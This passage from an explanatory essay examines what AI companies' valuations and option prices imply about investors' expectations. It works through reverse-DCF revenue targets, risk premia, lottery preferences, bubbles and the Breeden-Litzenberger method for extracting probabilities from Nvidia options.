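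OpenAI, which is still unlisted, had reportedly raised $11 billion by 6 November in a round that values it at $1.25 trillion. Its net revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of September, up 77% from a year earlier.

The calculation needs an exit multiple, which is the price-earnings ratio at which the shares will trade when the investor sells. If V is today's value, r the required return and T the number of years, then

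revenue needed = V × (1 + r)^T ÷ (net profit margin × exit multiple)

If investors require a return of 15% a year, each company's value has to double in five years, to $3.5 trillion for Anthropic and $2.5 trillion for OpenAI. The table gives the revenue each company would need by then, with the yearly growth in brackets.

| Net margin | Exit multiple | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | $391 billion (42%) | $279 billion (41%) |
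| 25% | 25 | $563 billion (53%) | $402 billion (52%) |
| 20% | 20 | $880 billion (67%) | $629 billion (66%) |

In the middle case, the two companies together need almost $1 trillion in annual revenue by late 2031, about eight times what they take in now. A multiple of 25 may be generous. At a multiple of 13, roughly where Nvidia traded in early December, Anthropic alone would need $1.08 trillion.

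Both companies may also have to issue new shares to pay for computing power. Anthropic had $895 billion of infrastructure commitments at the end of September, and OpenAI reportedly had more than $665 billion in July. If Anthropic increases its number of shares by 20% over the five years, its total value has to be 20% higher for each share to double in value, which raises the revenue needed in the middle case to $676 billion.

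The required growth rates for OpenAI and Anthropic are almost the same because investors value each company at about 25 times its current revenue. This is odd, since Anthropic has been growing much faster. Investors may expect its growth to slow sharply, or they may think OpenAI's customers are more likely to stay. The two valuations also may not be comparable, since one comes from a stock exchange and the other from a negotiation.

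### Funding rounds and pre-IPO futures

OpenAI's autumn funding round shows how loosely a negotiated valuation can be tied to events. In September investors offered $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). On 1 October the figure under discussion was $1.4 trillion, with revenue reportedly near $70 billion a year (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*). News came a week later that net revenue was only $50 billion, and by late October the target valuation was $1.25 trillion. Since 1 October the revenue figure had fallen by 29% and the valuation by 11%, though the two revenue figures may have measured different things.

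The protections attached to funding-round shares can greatly inflate the headline valuation. Suppose a company is equally likely to be worth $2 trillion or $500 billion, and an investor puts in $11 billion with the right to get at least that much back. The investor would break even with a stake of only 0.55%, receiving $11 billion in either case. Dividing $11 billion by 0.55% gives a headline valuation of $2 trillion, although the company's average value is $1.25 trillion. Such rights often end when a company lists, which reduces their value, but outsiders rarely know the exact terms.

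Statements by existing investors are weaker evidence still, because these investors gain if others believe the company is valuable. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that six of Anthropic's backers told the *Financial Times* in August that they expected the company to list at $2 trillion. In November one shareholder reportedly suggested aiming for a valuation closer to $1 trillion.

A listing improves the evidence gradually. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), roughly 5% of the larger share count. Employees and early investors usually cannot sell for some months, so in the first weeks the price depends heavily on the most eager buyers.

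Pre-IPO futures are bets on what an unlisted company is worth, and some cryptocurrency exchanges offer them. They look like market prices because they change every minute. The trouble is that nothing holds them in place. With an ordinary future on a listed share that pays no dividend,

futures price = share price × (1 + interest rate)^T

where T is the time in years until the contract ends. If the future costs more than this, a trader can borrow money, buy the share, sell the future and lock in a profit, which pushes the two prices back together. When a company is private, most traders can't buy the share, so a few enthusiastic buyers can drive the future far above any sensible value.

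Some of these contracts have no end date. Buyers pay sellers a regular fee when the contract trades above a reference price, and sellers pay buyers when it trades below. For a private company, the reference price must come from old funding rounds, occasional private sales or the contract's own recent price, and using the last of these partly compares the contract with itself. A future that settles at the share price soon after a fixed listing date is more useful because traders who guess wrong lose money within weeks, but its price is still a forecast of the share price, not of revenue.

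### Goldman Sachs's $19 trillion comparison

Calculations for single companies don't show whether all the valuations can be right at once. In November 2025, Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang of Goldman Sachs addressed this by comparing the increase in AI companies' valuations with the profit that AI might bring to the whole US economy (described in Lichtenberg 2025, *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom*).

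They first added up how much value companies directly involved in the AI boom, or close to it, had gained since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The total was more than $19 trillion. Chipmakers and hyperscalers made up much of it, and the three largest private AI developers contributed almost $1 trillion.

They then estimated the present value of the extra income that generative AI would bring to owners of capital in the US. Their main estimate was $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. Lichtenberg also cites estimates that AI could raise productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, eventually raising GDP and company earnings by roughly 15%.

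A simplified calculation, with inputs that are not Goldman's, shows why the range is so wide. US GDP is about $30 trillion, so a 15% gain is $4.5 trillion a year. If a third goes to owners of capital, they receive $1.5 trillion a year. If this income builds up in equal steps over ten years and then grows by 2% a year, its present value is $16.7 trillion at a discount rate of 8%, $11.7 trillion at 10% and $8.8 trillion at 12%, even though AI's effect on the economy is the same in all three cases.

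The increase in market value was at the top of Goldman's range and more than twice its main estimate. The gains of chipmakers and private AI developers alone exceeded $8 trillion, and these are easier to attribute to AI than the hyperscalers' gains. Wilson and Chang still thought the projected benefits were large enough to justify companies' current and planned investment. Prices could therefore be too high even if the data centres paid off, as in the example of the $100 data centre valued at $150.

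They named two ways in which investors might overpay. One is to assume that early profits will last despite competition. The other, which they called the "fallacy of aggregation", is to value each company as if it will win, although the companies can't all win. Suppose three developers compete for a market worth $3 trillion to its single winner. If investors give each developer a 50% chance, they will value the three at $4.5 trillion in total. Each valuation might look reasonable alone, but the chances add up to 150%.

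Both figures in this comparison are rough. The $19 trillion includes gains unrelated to AI, such as growth in Amazon's retail business, which makes the market look more optimistic about AI than it was. The $8 trillion covers income from the US economy only, while Nvidia and the hyperscalers sell all over the world, so the true limit on their combined value is higher. At least part of the total has grown a lot since then, as OpenAI and Anthropic are now worth about $3 trillion together.

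## Why a high share price need not mean high expected profits

When AI companies are worth far more than estimates of their future income seem to justify, as in Goldman's comparison, it is tempting to conclude that investors expect enormous profits. That conclusion rests on four premises:

- Investors require the same return however fast they expect the economy to grow.
- They value a dollar of profit equally whether AI has made them richer or poorer.
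- They give a small chance of a huge gain no more weight than its odds justify.
- They pay for a company's future cash, and not for the chance to sell the shares to someone else at a higher price.

The opposite conclusion, that low share prices mean investors expect little from AI, also requires the premise that shareholders of listed companies will receive much of what AI produces. All five premises are doubtful, but some of the doubts matter much more than others.

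### Faster growth can lower share prices

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today. Companies then have to offer a higher return to persuade them to hold shares. A simple version of this relationship is

r = 6% + γg

where g is the expected growth of the economy and γ (gamma) measures how strongly the required return responds to it. If profits grow at the same rate as the economy, the constant-growth formula P = C/(r − g) becomes

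price ÷ next year's cash = 1 / [6% + (γ − 1) × g]

| Expected growth | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 20 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| 10% a year | 100 | 16.7 | 6.25 |

If γ is 2, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 10% raises the required return from 10% to 26%. Future profits are much larger, but investors discount them so heavily that the ratio of price to next year's cash flow halves. If γ is 0.5, the required return rises only from 7% to 11%, and the ratio goes up fivefold. A rise in the ratio therefore implies lower expected growth if γ is 2, but an analyst who assumes a fixed discount rate would read it as optimism about growth.

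This is one of four reasons that *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives for calling the exercise "simply futile". Its weight depends on γ, whose value economists disagree about. They usually discuss its inverse, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. Growth raises share prices if the elasticity is above one and lowers them if it is below one, although the essay states the reverse. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), by the same three economists, notes that macroeconomists often assume a value below one, while finance researchers typically assume a value above one. It also cites an estimate of 0.1 from mortgage data, which implies a γ of 10.

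In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) work through the borderline case, where the elasticity is exactly one. In their model, the economy has a 4% chance each year of an AI-driven productivity boom. If investors are moderately risk-averse, that prospect raises the required return on shares from about 4.0% to 7.7% a year once AI makes up nearly the whole economy. Expected growth rises by the same amount, so the value of all future consumption stays at 49.5 times current consumption, the same as without AI.

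These calculations are about the average share. A reader of the essay by Chow and colleagues made the good point that chipmakers' profits may grow faster than the economy, so it makes sense to look at their price relative to other shares. Suppose γ is 2 and investors expect the economy to grow by 10% a year, so they require a return of 26% a year. Suppose also that a chipmaker's cash grows by 40% a year for ten years and then keeps pace with the economy. Its shares would cost about 27 times next year's cash, compared with 6.25 times for the average share.

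In this example, an analyst who assumed that the economy would grow by 2% a year, and used the matching discount rate of 10%, would underestimate the growth investors expect from the chipmaker, because growth of only about 14% a year would explain the same ratio of 27. So if investors expect an economic boom and γ is above one, a standard reverse DCF of an AI company underestimates the growth they expect from it. The growth argument is a strong reason not to infer AI expectations from the level of the whole market, but it doesn't explain why AI shares would be expensive compared with others.

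The comparison also depends on what Nvidia would be worth if investors expected no advanced AI, which, as another reader of the essay pointed out, nobody can observe. Chow and colleagues prefer real interest rates as evidence on AI timelines, because expectations of rapid growth and of extinction should both raise them. However, Andrews and Farboodi note in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026) that uncertainty about future consumption can lower these rates.

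### AI shares as insurance

Investors who fear for their incomes may hold AI shares as insurance, and *Hedging the Singularity* models how much this could add to the price.

The model divides people into households, who trade listed shares, and AI owners, who hold founders' stakes and other private claims that households cannot buy. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. In the paper's main version, total consumption then rises by 50% but the households' share of it halves, so their consumption falls by a quarter (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). Listed AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Their dividends more than triple, while those of other companies rise by 20%.

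An extra dollar is worth more to people who have become poorer. Under the paper's assumption about risk aversion, the value of a dollar varies with consumption to the power of minus four. After the singularity, households consume 75% of what they otherwise would have, so a dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to them (0.75⁻⁴). A post-singularity payment with a 1% chance of arriving therefore affects the share price roughly as if its chance were 3%.

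If the chance of a singularity is 1% a year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times. If the chance is 0.1%, the figures are 10.4 and 9.8. Part of the gap comes from AI companies' higher expected dividends rather than from insurance. To separate the two effects, the table varies only what happens to households, with dividends and the 1% chance held fixed. The first row is the paper's result, and the other two come from solving its equations again.

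| Household consumption after a singularity | Price of AI shares ÷ dividend | Price of other shares ÷ dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 25% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| Stays the same | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Rises by 50% | 9.1 | 8.8 |

The price of AI shares varies almost threefold across the rows, although investors expect the same profits in each. In the first row, more than half of the price pays for insurance.

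The last row also shows that the premium on AI shares depends largely on households being unable to buy the private stakes. If they could buy them, they would share fully in the 50% gain and have nothing to insure against, so the premium would almost disappear. Some of the companies that will earn the profits may not exist yet, so no financial reform could put all of them on sale. Still, the model implies that a listing such as Anthropic's should reduce the premium a little, because it gives ordinary investors a stake they could not buy before.

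The mechanism is sound, but the size of the effect is a guess, because nobody has measured how far a singularity would cut investors' consumption and the paper's values are assumptions. The results are also very sensitive to those values. In a more extreme version, where output rises tenfold and household consumption halves, AI shares become so valuable as insurance that they have no finite price in the model.

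The model also treats everyone who trades shares as one typical household that stands to lose. But wealthy people own most shares, and many of them depend little on wages. If they expect to gain from AI, they don't need the insurance, and the last row of the table describes them better than the first. The paper does offer some evidence from prices. Since 2015, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500, though the paper acknowledges that faster earnings growth accounts for part of that.

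### A taste for long shots

Most people would rather have a 0.1% chance of $5,000 than a certain $5, although the two are worth the same on average. Most would also rather lose $5 for certain than face a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained both choices by proposing that people give small probabilities too much weight in their decisions, even when they know the odds. Their formula for the weight on an extreme outcome with probability P is

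w(P) = P^δ / [P^δ + (1 − P)^δ]^(1/δ)

Experiments suggest that δ is about 0.65. A 1% chance of a jackpot then gets a weight of about 4.7%, and a 0.1% chance gets about 1.1%.

*Stocks as Lotteries* (Barberis and Huang, 2008) shows that investors may pay extra for a share with a small chance of a huge success. In standard theory they wouldn't, because they spread their money across many companies, so one company's small chance of a huge success hardly changes their total wealth. In the paper's model, some investors put a large amount into the one lottery-like share, since only a large holding gives them a real chance of becoming rich. Others avoid it completely. Both groups are equally satisfied at the market price, which is high enough that the share earns less on average than a safe asset.

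*Lottery Preferences and AI Stock Exuberance* (Dedyo 2026), an undergraduate thesis that Barberis supervised, gives a worked example. A share pays 10 with a probability of 9% and otherwise nothing, so its average payment is 0.90. If the safe return is 2%, the share is worth 0.882 to an investor with no taste for long shots. In the model it sells for 0.896, about 1.5% more, and its average return at that price is 0.5%.

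Professional traders could bet against such shares, but Barberis and Huang argue that the risks and costs of short selling would keep them from removing the whole premium. If the price does soar, a short seller can lose many times what the bet could have earned. Barberis and Huang suggest that their result explains the poor average returns on newly listed companies, whose value often depends on the chance of spectacular growth.

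AI companies seem to fit this description, but Dedyo's study of their prices gives only weak support for the effect. He first looked at the returns of 31 AI shares over the previous 12 months. A few had risen spectacularly, but the returns as a whole were not lopsided enough to produce any lottery premium in the model. He then assumed that investors see a 1% chance of Alphabet winning the race to artificial general intelligence, which would make its shares worth 231% more. Under that assumption, the model estimates that the shares are overpriced by 1.6% if the excitement fades over five years, about 5% if it takes ten, and 15.5% if it takes twenty.

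Even 5% is probably too high. The model assumes that Alphabet's shares move independently of the market, so investors would require only the safe return of 3%, less about half a percentage point for their taste for long shots. Dedyo measures the overpricing against a required return of 8.4%. Most of the gap between the two returns is the 5.4 points that Dedyo includes for market risk and the model leaves out. The model also assumes that the lottery-like share is a tiny part of the market, but Alphabet was worth about $3.4 trillion.

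Investors' taste for long shots may explain a meaningful part of the share price of small AI companies that will either fail or multiply in value, but it seems to explain only a minor part for the very large companies that dominate the market.

### Is it a bubble?

Investors can also pay more than a company's future cash is worth because they hope to sell the shares at a still higher price. Wang and Chen write this as

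price = fundamental value + bubble

where the fundamental value is the present value of the expected cash. People who buy into a bubble don't need to be wrong about profits, but they do need the bubble to keep growing. Suppose a share costs 100, of which 20 is bubble, and investors require a return of 11%. If they see a 10% chance each year that the bubble bursts and becomes worthless, it has to grow by 23% in every year that it survives, since 0.9 × 1.233 = 1.11. After five years the bubble would be 57. The share price would tell an analyst less and less about profits.

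There are several reasons to suspect a bubble. Wang and Chen point out that spending has grown faster than revenue in some parts of the industry, and that investors have put high values on productivity gains that have yet to produce any cash. Pessimists find it hard to bet against the shares, and professionals who recognise a bubble may prefer to buy in and profit while prices rise. Some of the people who benefit from the enthusiasm have called it excessive. Dedyo recounts that in August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI", and that Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos spoke of "kind of an industrial bubble" two months later. Both also predicted that AI would be immensely important. AI could be that important and its shares still be overpriced, just as the internet became central to the economy after many internet companies of the late 1990s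 had proved wildly overpriced.

However, executives are backing their forecasts with a great deal of money. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the spending of five large technology companies makes sense only if AI multiplies productivity in their sector by about 2.7. If the companies aren't destroying value, someone with detailed knowledge of the business expects large profits. But they may be destroying value, because executives can be overoptimistic like anyone else.

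Share prices can also soar and then fall without there having been a bubble. Wang and Chen cite research by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi in which the shares of innovative companies follow this pattern while investors learn how useful a new technology is. Even a crash would not prove that there had been a bubble. Suppose investors correctly see a 10% chance that a share is worth 640 and a 90% chance that it is worth 40. They pay 100, the probability-weighted average. There is then a 90% chance that the share loses 60% of its value, even though the original price was fair.

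Nobody can observe a share's fundamental value. An analyst who finds that a share costs more than a model's estimate may have found a bubble, or may have used the wrong discount rate or ignored the share's value as insurance. Wang and Chen call this the joint-test problem, following the economist Eugene Fama's argument that any test for mispricing also tests the pricing model it uses.

In May 2026, Wang and Chen thought that bubbles were confined to parts of the industry. They were most suspicious of private developers of AI models, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They were less suspicious of the largest listed suppliers, which had real revenue and high margins. Prices since then broadly fit that ranking. In early December Nvidia traded at about 13 times its current yearly profit, which leaves little room for a bubble unless that profit is about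 to fall, as it could if Nvidia's customers are spending money they will never earn back. The valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, at about 25 times revenue, depend far more on hopes that nobody can check yet.

### Gains that shareholders never receive

A low share price can be just as misleading as a high one. In one scenario, AI adds $10 trillion a year to the world's output. Customers and workers keep 80% of it through lower prices and higher wages, which leaves $2 trillion of profit. Half of that goes to private companies and companies not yet founded, and new taxes take half of the rest. Shareholders of today's listed companies receive $500 billion. In a second scenario, AI adds only $1 trillion a year and listed companies keep half, so their shareholders again receive $500 billion. With the same discount rate, share prices would be identical in the two scenarios, though AI's effect on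 the economy is ten times as large in the first.

Chow and colleagues think governments may well try to nationalise any company that develops transformative AI. They also mention that companies might limit their investors' profits themselves. When they wrote, OpenAI capped those profits, and others had proposed a "Windfall Clause", a promise to donate profits above some threshold. They add that a private company might win the race, in which case its gains might not show up in stock indexes. That objection was stronger in January 2023, before Anthropic had listed. It was always weaker for chipmakers because, as a reader replied, most of them are publicly traded, and private rivals struggle to displace them.

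In the extreme case, AI causes human extinction and shares become worthless. Investors who expected AI to become extremely powerful soon, and thought it might kill everyone, would therefore pay less for AI companies than investors who expected it to be equally powerful but safe. In *Hedging the Singularity*, if one singularity in five causes extinction, the price of AI shares falls from 26.5 times their dividend to 20.5 times.

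How the gains are divided also affects how much insurance investors want. If private owners take most of the gains, listed companies earn less, but households have more reason to buy shares in listed companies as protection. If a government credibly promised to tax the winners and compensate everyone else, households would need less protection. AI shares would then be cheaper even if the companies paid the same dividends.

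## Reading probabilities from option prices

A share price averages over all the outcomes investors think possible, so a likely, modest success and an unlikely, enormous one can produce the same price. Option prices can distinguish the two up to a point, because investors trade many options on the same share, and each pays out over a different range of outcomes.

### What options pay

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on or before a set date, the expiry. A put option is the right to sell at the strike. If S is the share price at expiry and K is the strike, the two pay

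call: max(S − K, 0)

put: max(K − S, 0)

A call with a strike of 150 pays 30 if the share ends at 180 and nothing if it ends at 120. A put with the same strike pays 30 if the share ends at 120 and nothing if it ends at 180. Holders can let an option lapse, so they can lose no more than they paid for it.

In the earlier example, a share costs 100 either because investors are certain it is worth that much or because they see a 95% chance that it is worth 80 and a 5% chance that it is worth 480. We assume that its true value becomes known before the options expire, and we ignore interest. A call with a strike of 200 is then worthless to the investors who are certain. To the others it is worth 14 (5% of 280), and a call with a strike of 400 is worth 4 (5% of 80).

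The two call prices also imply the probability of the one outcome in which the calls pay anything. Raising the strike from 200 to 400 lowers the payoff in that outcome by 200 and the call's price by 10, so the probability must be 10/200, or 5%.

### From two calls to a probability

The same comparison works with real prices. An analyst imagines setting up a call spread by buying a call with strike K₁ and selling one with a slightly higher strike K₂.

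| Share price at expiry | Payoff of the pair |
|---|---|
| Below K₁ | 0 |
| Between K₁ and K₂ | S − K₁ |
| Above K₂ | K₂ − K₁ |

If the strikes are close together, the share is unlikely to end between them, and the pair is almost a simple bet that pays K₂ − K₁ if the share ends above them. Dividing by K₂ − K₁ turns it into a bet that pays $1, which costs [C(K₁) − C(K₂)]/(K₂ − K₁) today, where C(K) is the price of a call with strike K. A certain dollar in T years costs e^(−rT), where r is the safe interest rate. The probability is the price of the bet divided by the price of the certain dollar:

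probability ≈ e^(rT) × [C(K₁) − C(K₂)] / (K₂ − K₁)

The answer always lies between the probability of ending above K₂ and the slightly larger probability of ending above K₁.

Probabilities read from option prices are risk-neutral, which means they mix investors' beliefs with their attitude to risk. Chen and Kay describe such probabilities as rescaled prices of claims that pay in only one state of the world. Suppose $1 paid only in an AI boom costs 8 cents, and $1 paid only if there is no boom costs 88 cents. Buying both guarantees $1, so a certain dollar costs 96 cents, and the risk-neutral probability of a boom is 8/96, about 8.3%. Investors who want insurance against a boom might pay 8 cents even if they believe the chance is only 5%. Inferring their beliefs from the 8.3% requires further assumptions about their attitude to risk.

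### The whole distribution

Repeating the calculation at every strike gives the probability of ending above each possible price, and so the whole distribution. Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger published the general formula in 1978. It starts from the price of a call as a discounted average payoff:

C(K) = e^(−rT) × ∫ (S − K) f(S) dS, taken over all S above K

Here f is the risk-neutral density, which gives the probability per dollar of ending near each price. Raising the strike by a small amount lowers the payoff by that amount wherever the share ends above the strike, so the first derivative is

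∂C/∂K = −e^(−rT) × (probability that S is above K)

This is the call-spread formula for strikes that are infinitely close together. The probability of ending above K falls as K rises, and the rate at which it falls is the density. Differentiating again therefore gives the Breeden-Litzenberger formula:

f(K) = e^(rT) × ∂²C/∂K²

When strikes are a distance h apart, the second derivative is approximately [C(K − h) − 2C(K) + C(K + h)]/h². The numerator is the cost of buying one call at K − h and one at K + h, and selling two at K. This trade, called a butterfly, pays only if the share price at expiry is within h of K.

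### Nvidia's chance of more than doubling

In mid-2024 Nvidia's shares cost about $124. A call that expired on 18 December 2026 cost $15.00 with a strike of $275 and $14.50 with a strike of $280. The difference is 50 cents on a gap of $5:

($15.00 − $14.50) / $5 = 10%

The options had about two and a half years to run. At an assumed interest rate of 4.5%, e^(rT) is about 1.12. Multiplying the earlier answer by this gives a risk-neutral probability of about 11% that Nvidia's share price would more than double by late 2026.

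The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the option prices. An error of ten cents in the $275 call, less than 1% of its price, changes the unadjusted estimate by two percentage points. The estimate is 12% if the right price was $15.10 and 8% if it was $14.90. If both quotes were wrong by ten cents in opposite directions, it could be as low as 6% or as high as 14%.

Using strikes further apart reduces this problem. With a gap of $50, a ten-cent error moves the answer by only 0.2 percentage points. But the answer is then less specific, because it averages the chances of ending above every price in a $50 range.

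Faisal reported a Nvidia share price of $139.58 for 4 December 2026, two weeks before the options expired. The shares would have had to rise by 97% to reach the $275 strike. In early October, Nvidia's value of nearly $6 trillion worked out to about $248 a share, so a rise of 11% would have taken the price past the strike.

If the shares finish below $275, that won't show that 11% was too high. They would finish below $275 89% of the time if the chance of reaching it were 11%, 99% of the time if it were 1%, and 70% of the time if it were 30%, so a single miss barely helps distinguish these probabilities. Among 100 independent forecasts of 11%, about 11 should come true, and anything from five to 17 would be unsurprising. Collecting 100 such forecasts from one company, over separate periods of two and a half years, would take 250 years. Even then, the number that came true need not be close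 to 11, because 11% is a risk-neutral probability.

### Cleaning the quotes

Analysts who want to estimate more than one probability first discard bad prices. In mid-2024, data pages still listed Nvidia calls with strikes above $280 whose last trades seem to predate the ten-for-one share split that June. Call prices jumped between the $280 and $290 strikes, and a call spread across that gap would have compared an option on a post-split share with one on a pre-split share.

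Prices that are less obviously out of date also distort the estimate. When Nvidia's share price rose by $1, a call like the two above gained about 33 cents. If one of them last traded in the morning and the other in the afternoon, and the share price moved by $1 in between, the estimated probability would be wrong by more than six percentage points. Analysts therefore prefer the midpoint between the current offers to buy and sell over the last traded price, and they exclude options that rarely trade.

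Some bad quotes can be spotted because they imply a risk-free profit. *Shallow Representation of Option Implied Information* (Lin, 2026) lists the conditions that rule this out. For calls with the same expiry, the price must never rise as the strike rises, and a butterfly must never have a negative cost. Suppose a call with a strike of $285 had been quoted at $13.90. Buying a butterfly, which means buying the $275 and $285 calls and selling two $280 calls, would have cost $15.00 + $13.90 − $29.00 = −$0.10. A trader would have been paid ten cents to take a position that could never lose money, and the Breeden-Litzenberger formula would have given a negative probability. At least one of the three prices must have been wrong or out of date.

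### Adjusting for early exercise

The formulas assume that holders can exercise an option only at expiry. Holders of options on individual US shares can exercise them at any time before that, and this right can add to the price.

The right to exercise a call early is worth nothing if the share pays no dividend, because waiting lets the holder keep the strike money and earn interest on it, but a dividend can change this. Nvidia's latest was $0.25 a share, and anyone who bought the shares on or after 2 December 2026 missed it, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's $6 Billion Dividend* (2026). The last close before that date was $154.57, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Ends at $154.57 With Volume at 0.21 Times Five-Day Average* (2026). Someone with a $50 call expiring on 18 December could have exercised it on 1 December to collect the 25 cents. Paying the $50 seventeen days early would have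 cost about 12 cents in interest at 5%, so this was probably worth doing. The holder of a $275 call would have had no reason to exercise it, because the share cost only $154.57 in the market.

Early exercise therefore matters little for calls with strikes far above the share price, the ones that carry information about a boom. It matters more for calls with low strikes, and for puts, whose holders may want to receive the strike price sooner. Analysts usually adjust for it with a model that works backwards from expiry and checks at each step whether exercising the option is worth more than keeping it. They find the volatility at which the model's price matches the quoted one, then use that volatility to recalculate the price without the right to exercise early.

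### Drawing a curve through the prices

Differentiating raw prices twice gives nonsense even after careful cleaning. On a reasonable estimate, a butterfly on Nvidia with strikes of $275, $280 and $285 should have cost less than two cents. A ten-cent error in the middle quote changes that cost by 20 cents, more than ten times the estimate.

*Transfer Learning (Il)liquidity* (Conti and Morelli, 2026) describes the usual remedy. The analyst converts each option price into an implied volatility, draws a smooth curve through the volatilities, converts the curve back into prices at closely spaced strikes, and then differentiates those prices twice. It is easier to draw a smooth curve through volatilities than through prices because volatilities change much less from one strike to the next.

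The conversion uses the Black-Scholes formula, which assumes that returns follow a bell curve with a constant volatility σ. For a share that costs S₀ today and pays no dividend,

C = S₀ × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S₀/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and N(d₂) is the risk-neutral probability that the share ends above the strike. Implied volatility is the σ that makes the Black-Scholes formula match the option's price. If the formula's assumptions were true, every strike would give the same σ. Lin notes that different strikes have given different values since the crash of October 1987, and treats implied volatility as a correction that changes the formula's bell curve into the distribution implied by the prices.

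A single volatility of about 51% matches the prices of both Nvidia calls to within two cents. It gives a 10.4% probability of ending above $277.50, compared with 11.2% directly from the quotes. The entire gap is due to a difference of about 0.05 percentage points between the two calls' implied volatilities, which is too small to see on most charts. This is why Lin warns that a curve can fit implied volatilities well and still give the wrong density. The density depends on the curve's slope and curvature as well as its height, and a small ripple changes the slope and curvature a lot.

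Newer methods replace hand-picked curves with neural networks. Conti and Morelli train one on a market with plentiful option prices and then adjust it to a market with few. In tests where they hid most of the quotes, the network could recover the density from as few as three quotes. With so few quotes, most of the density's shape comes from the first market. The method therefore suits a thinly traded share that behaves like others, but it would be poor at detecting an unusual belief about one AI company.

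*Inverse Learning of Latent Risk-Neutral Densities from Irregular Option Quotes*, by Shikhman, Dash and colleagues (2026), tests how well current methods work. Nobody can observe the true distribution in a real market, so they generated artificial option prices from distributions they had chosen. Of the six methods in their main comparison, a blend of two Black-Scholes-style curves matched the prices best and was the most accurate overall. But matching prices more closely did not guarantee a better estimate of the extremes. One of the neural networks had price errors more than twice as large as the blend's, yet its error was 39% smaller in locating the 1st percentile, the level below which only 1% of outcomes fall.

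They also hid 524 real prices of options on India's NIFTY share index and used each method to estimate them. The blend was again the most accurate, with a typical error of about 0.017% of the index level. The neural network's error was about 20 times as large, even after they adjusted it to each day's visible prices. Simple curves fitted separately to each expiry therefore still work very well for recovering missing prices. Shikhman and colleagues stress that this test can check only prices, because the true density is unknown.

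### Beyond the last strike

Option prices give almost no detail about outcomes above the highest strike or below the lowest. Shikhman and colleagues constructed two probability densities that gave identical prices at every strike in their range, even though they distributed about 3% of the probability differently below the lowest strike. The same problem arises above the highest strike, and outcomes there matter more for AI.

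The highest usable strike in the Nvidia example was $280. Option prices at strikes up to $280 determine the chance that the share ends above $280, which is about 10% on the smoothed curve. They also determine the average share price in those cases, about $440, because the value of the $280 call depends on how far above $280 the share ends. Any upper tail with that chance and that average fits every quoted price equally well, and the table compares four such tails.

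| Assumed outcomes above $280 | Chance above $500 | Chance above $1,000 | Chance above $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-Scholes curve continues | 2.3% | 0.22% | 0.01% |
| Power law: chance falls by 85% each time the price doubles | 2.1% | 0.31% | 0.05% |
| Share ends at either $300 or $2,500 | 0.65% | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Share always ends at $440 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are deliberately artificial, but an analyst could reasonably defend either of the first two. Those two give nearly the same chance of passing $500, but their chances of passing $2,000 differ about fourfold. At $2,000 a share, Nvidia would be worth about $48 trillion at its latest share count. Investors' beliefs about transformative AI might be expected to show up in this range, but the probability there comes from the curve the analyst chose to attach.

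Option prices do put a ceiling on the far tail. Whenever the share ends above some high price X, a call with strike K pays at least X − K, so

probability of ending above X ≤ e^(rT) × C(K) / (X − K)

With the $280 call at $14.50, the risk-neutral probability of the share price ending above $1,000 could be at most 2.3%, and of it ending above $2,000 at most 0.9%. Someone who claimed in mid-2024 that option prices implied a 5% chance of a $2,000 share price by December 2026 would have been wrong, whatever shape they assumed for the tail of the distribution. Without the price of a call at a higher strike, though, the lower limit on both probabilities is zero.

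Higher strikes would narrow the range, but exchanges tend to add them only after the share price has risen. A price of $280 values Nvidia at about $6.8 trillion, not much more than its peak in October 2026, when AI had not yet transformed the economy. Ordinary commercial success could therefore have taken the shares to every strike that was usable in 2024. Options on single shares also rarely last more than about three years, so an investor who expected a transformation in the 2030s could not use them to bet on it directly.

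## From option prices to real-world odds of a boom or a crash

The mid-2024 prices of Nvidia calls with strikes of $275 and $280 implied an 11% chance that the shares would more than double by 18 December 2026. This is a risk-neutral probability, which reflects investors' attitude to risk as well as the chance they assigned to the outcome. An analyst has to remove the effect of that attitude to find the chance itself, called the real-world probability.

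### What a dollar is worth in a crash

Suppose investors see a 10% chance that the market will crash next year. A crash would make them poorer, so they would value an extra dollar more; suppose they would value it twice as much. Each outcome's weight in prices is its probability times the value of a dollar in that outcome. The weight is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for a crash and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for no crash. The risk-neutral probability of a crash is therefore 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. Ignoring interest, investors would pay about 18 cents for a contract that pays $1 in a crash, although they expect to collect only 10 cents.

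If p is the real-world probability, q is the risk-neutral one, and a dollar is worth k times as much in the outcome as it is otherwise, then

q/(1 − q) = k × p/(1 − p)

Given k, an analyst can calculate p from q. The 11% for Nvidia becomes about 6% if a dollar is worth twice as much when Nvidia doubles as when it doesn't, and about 20% if it is worth half as much.

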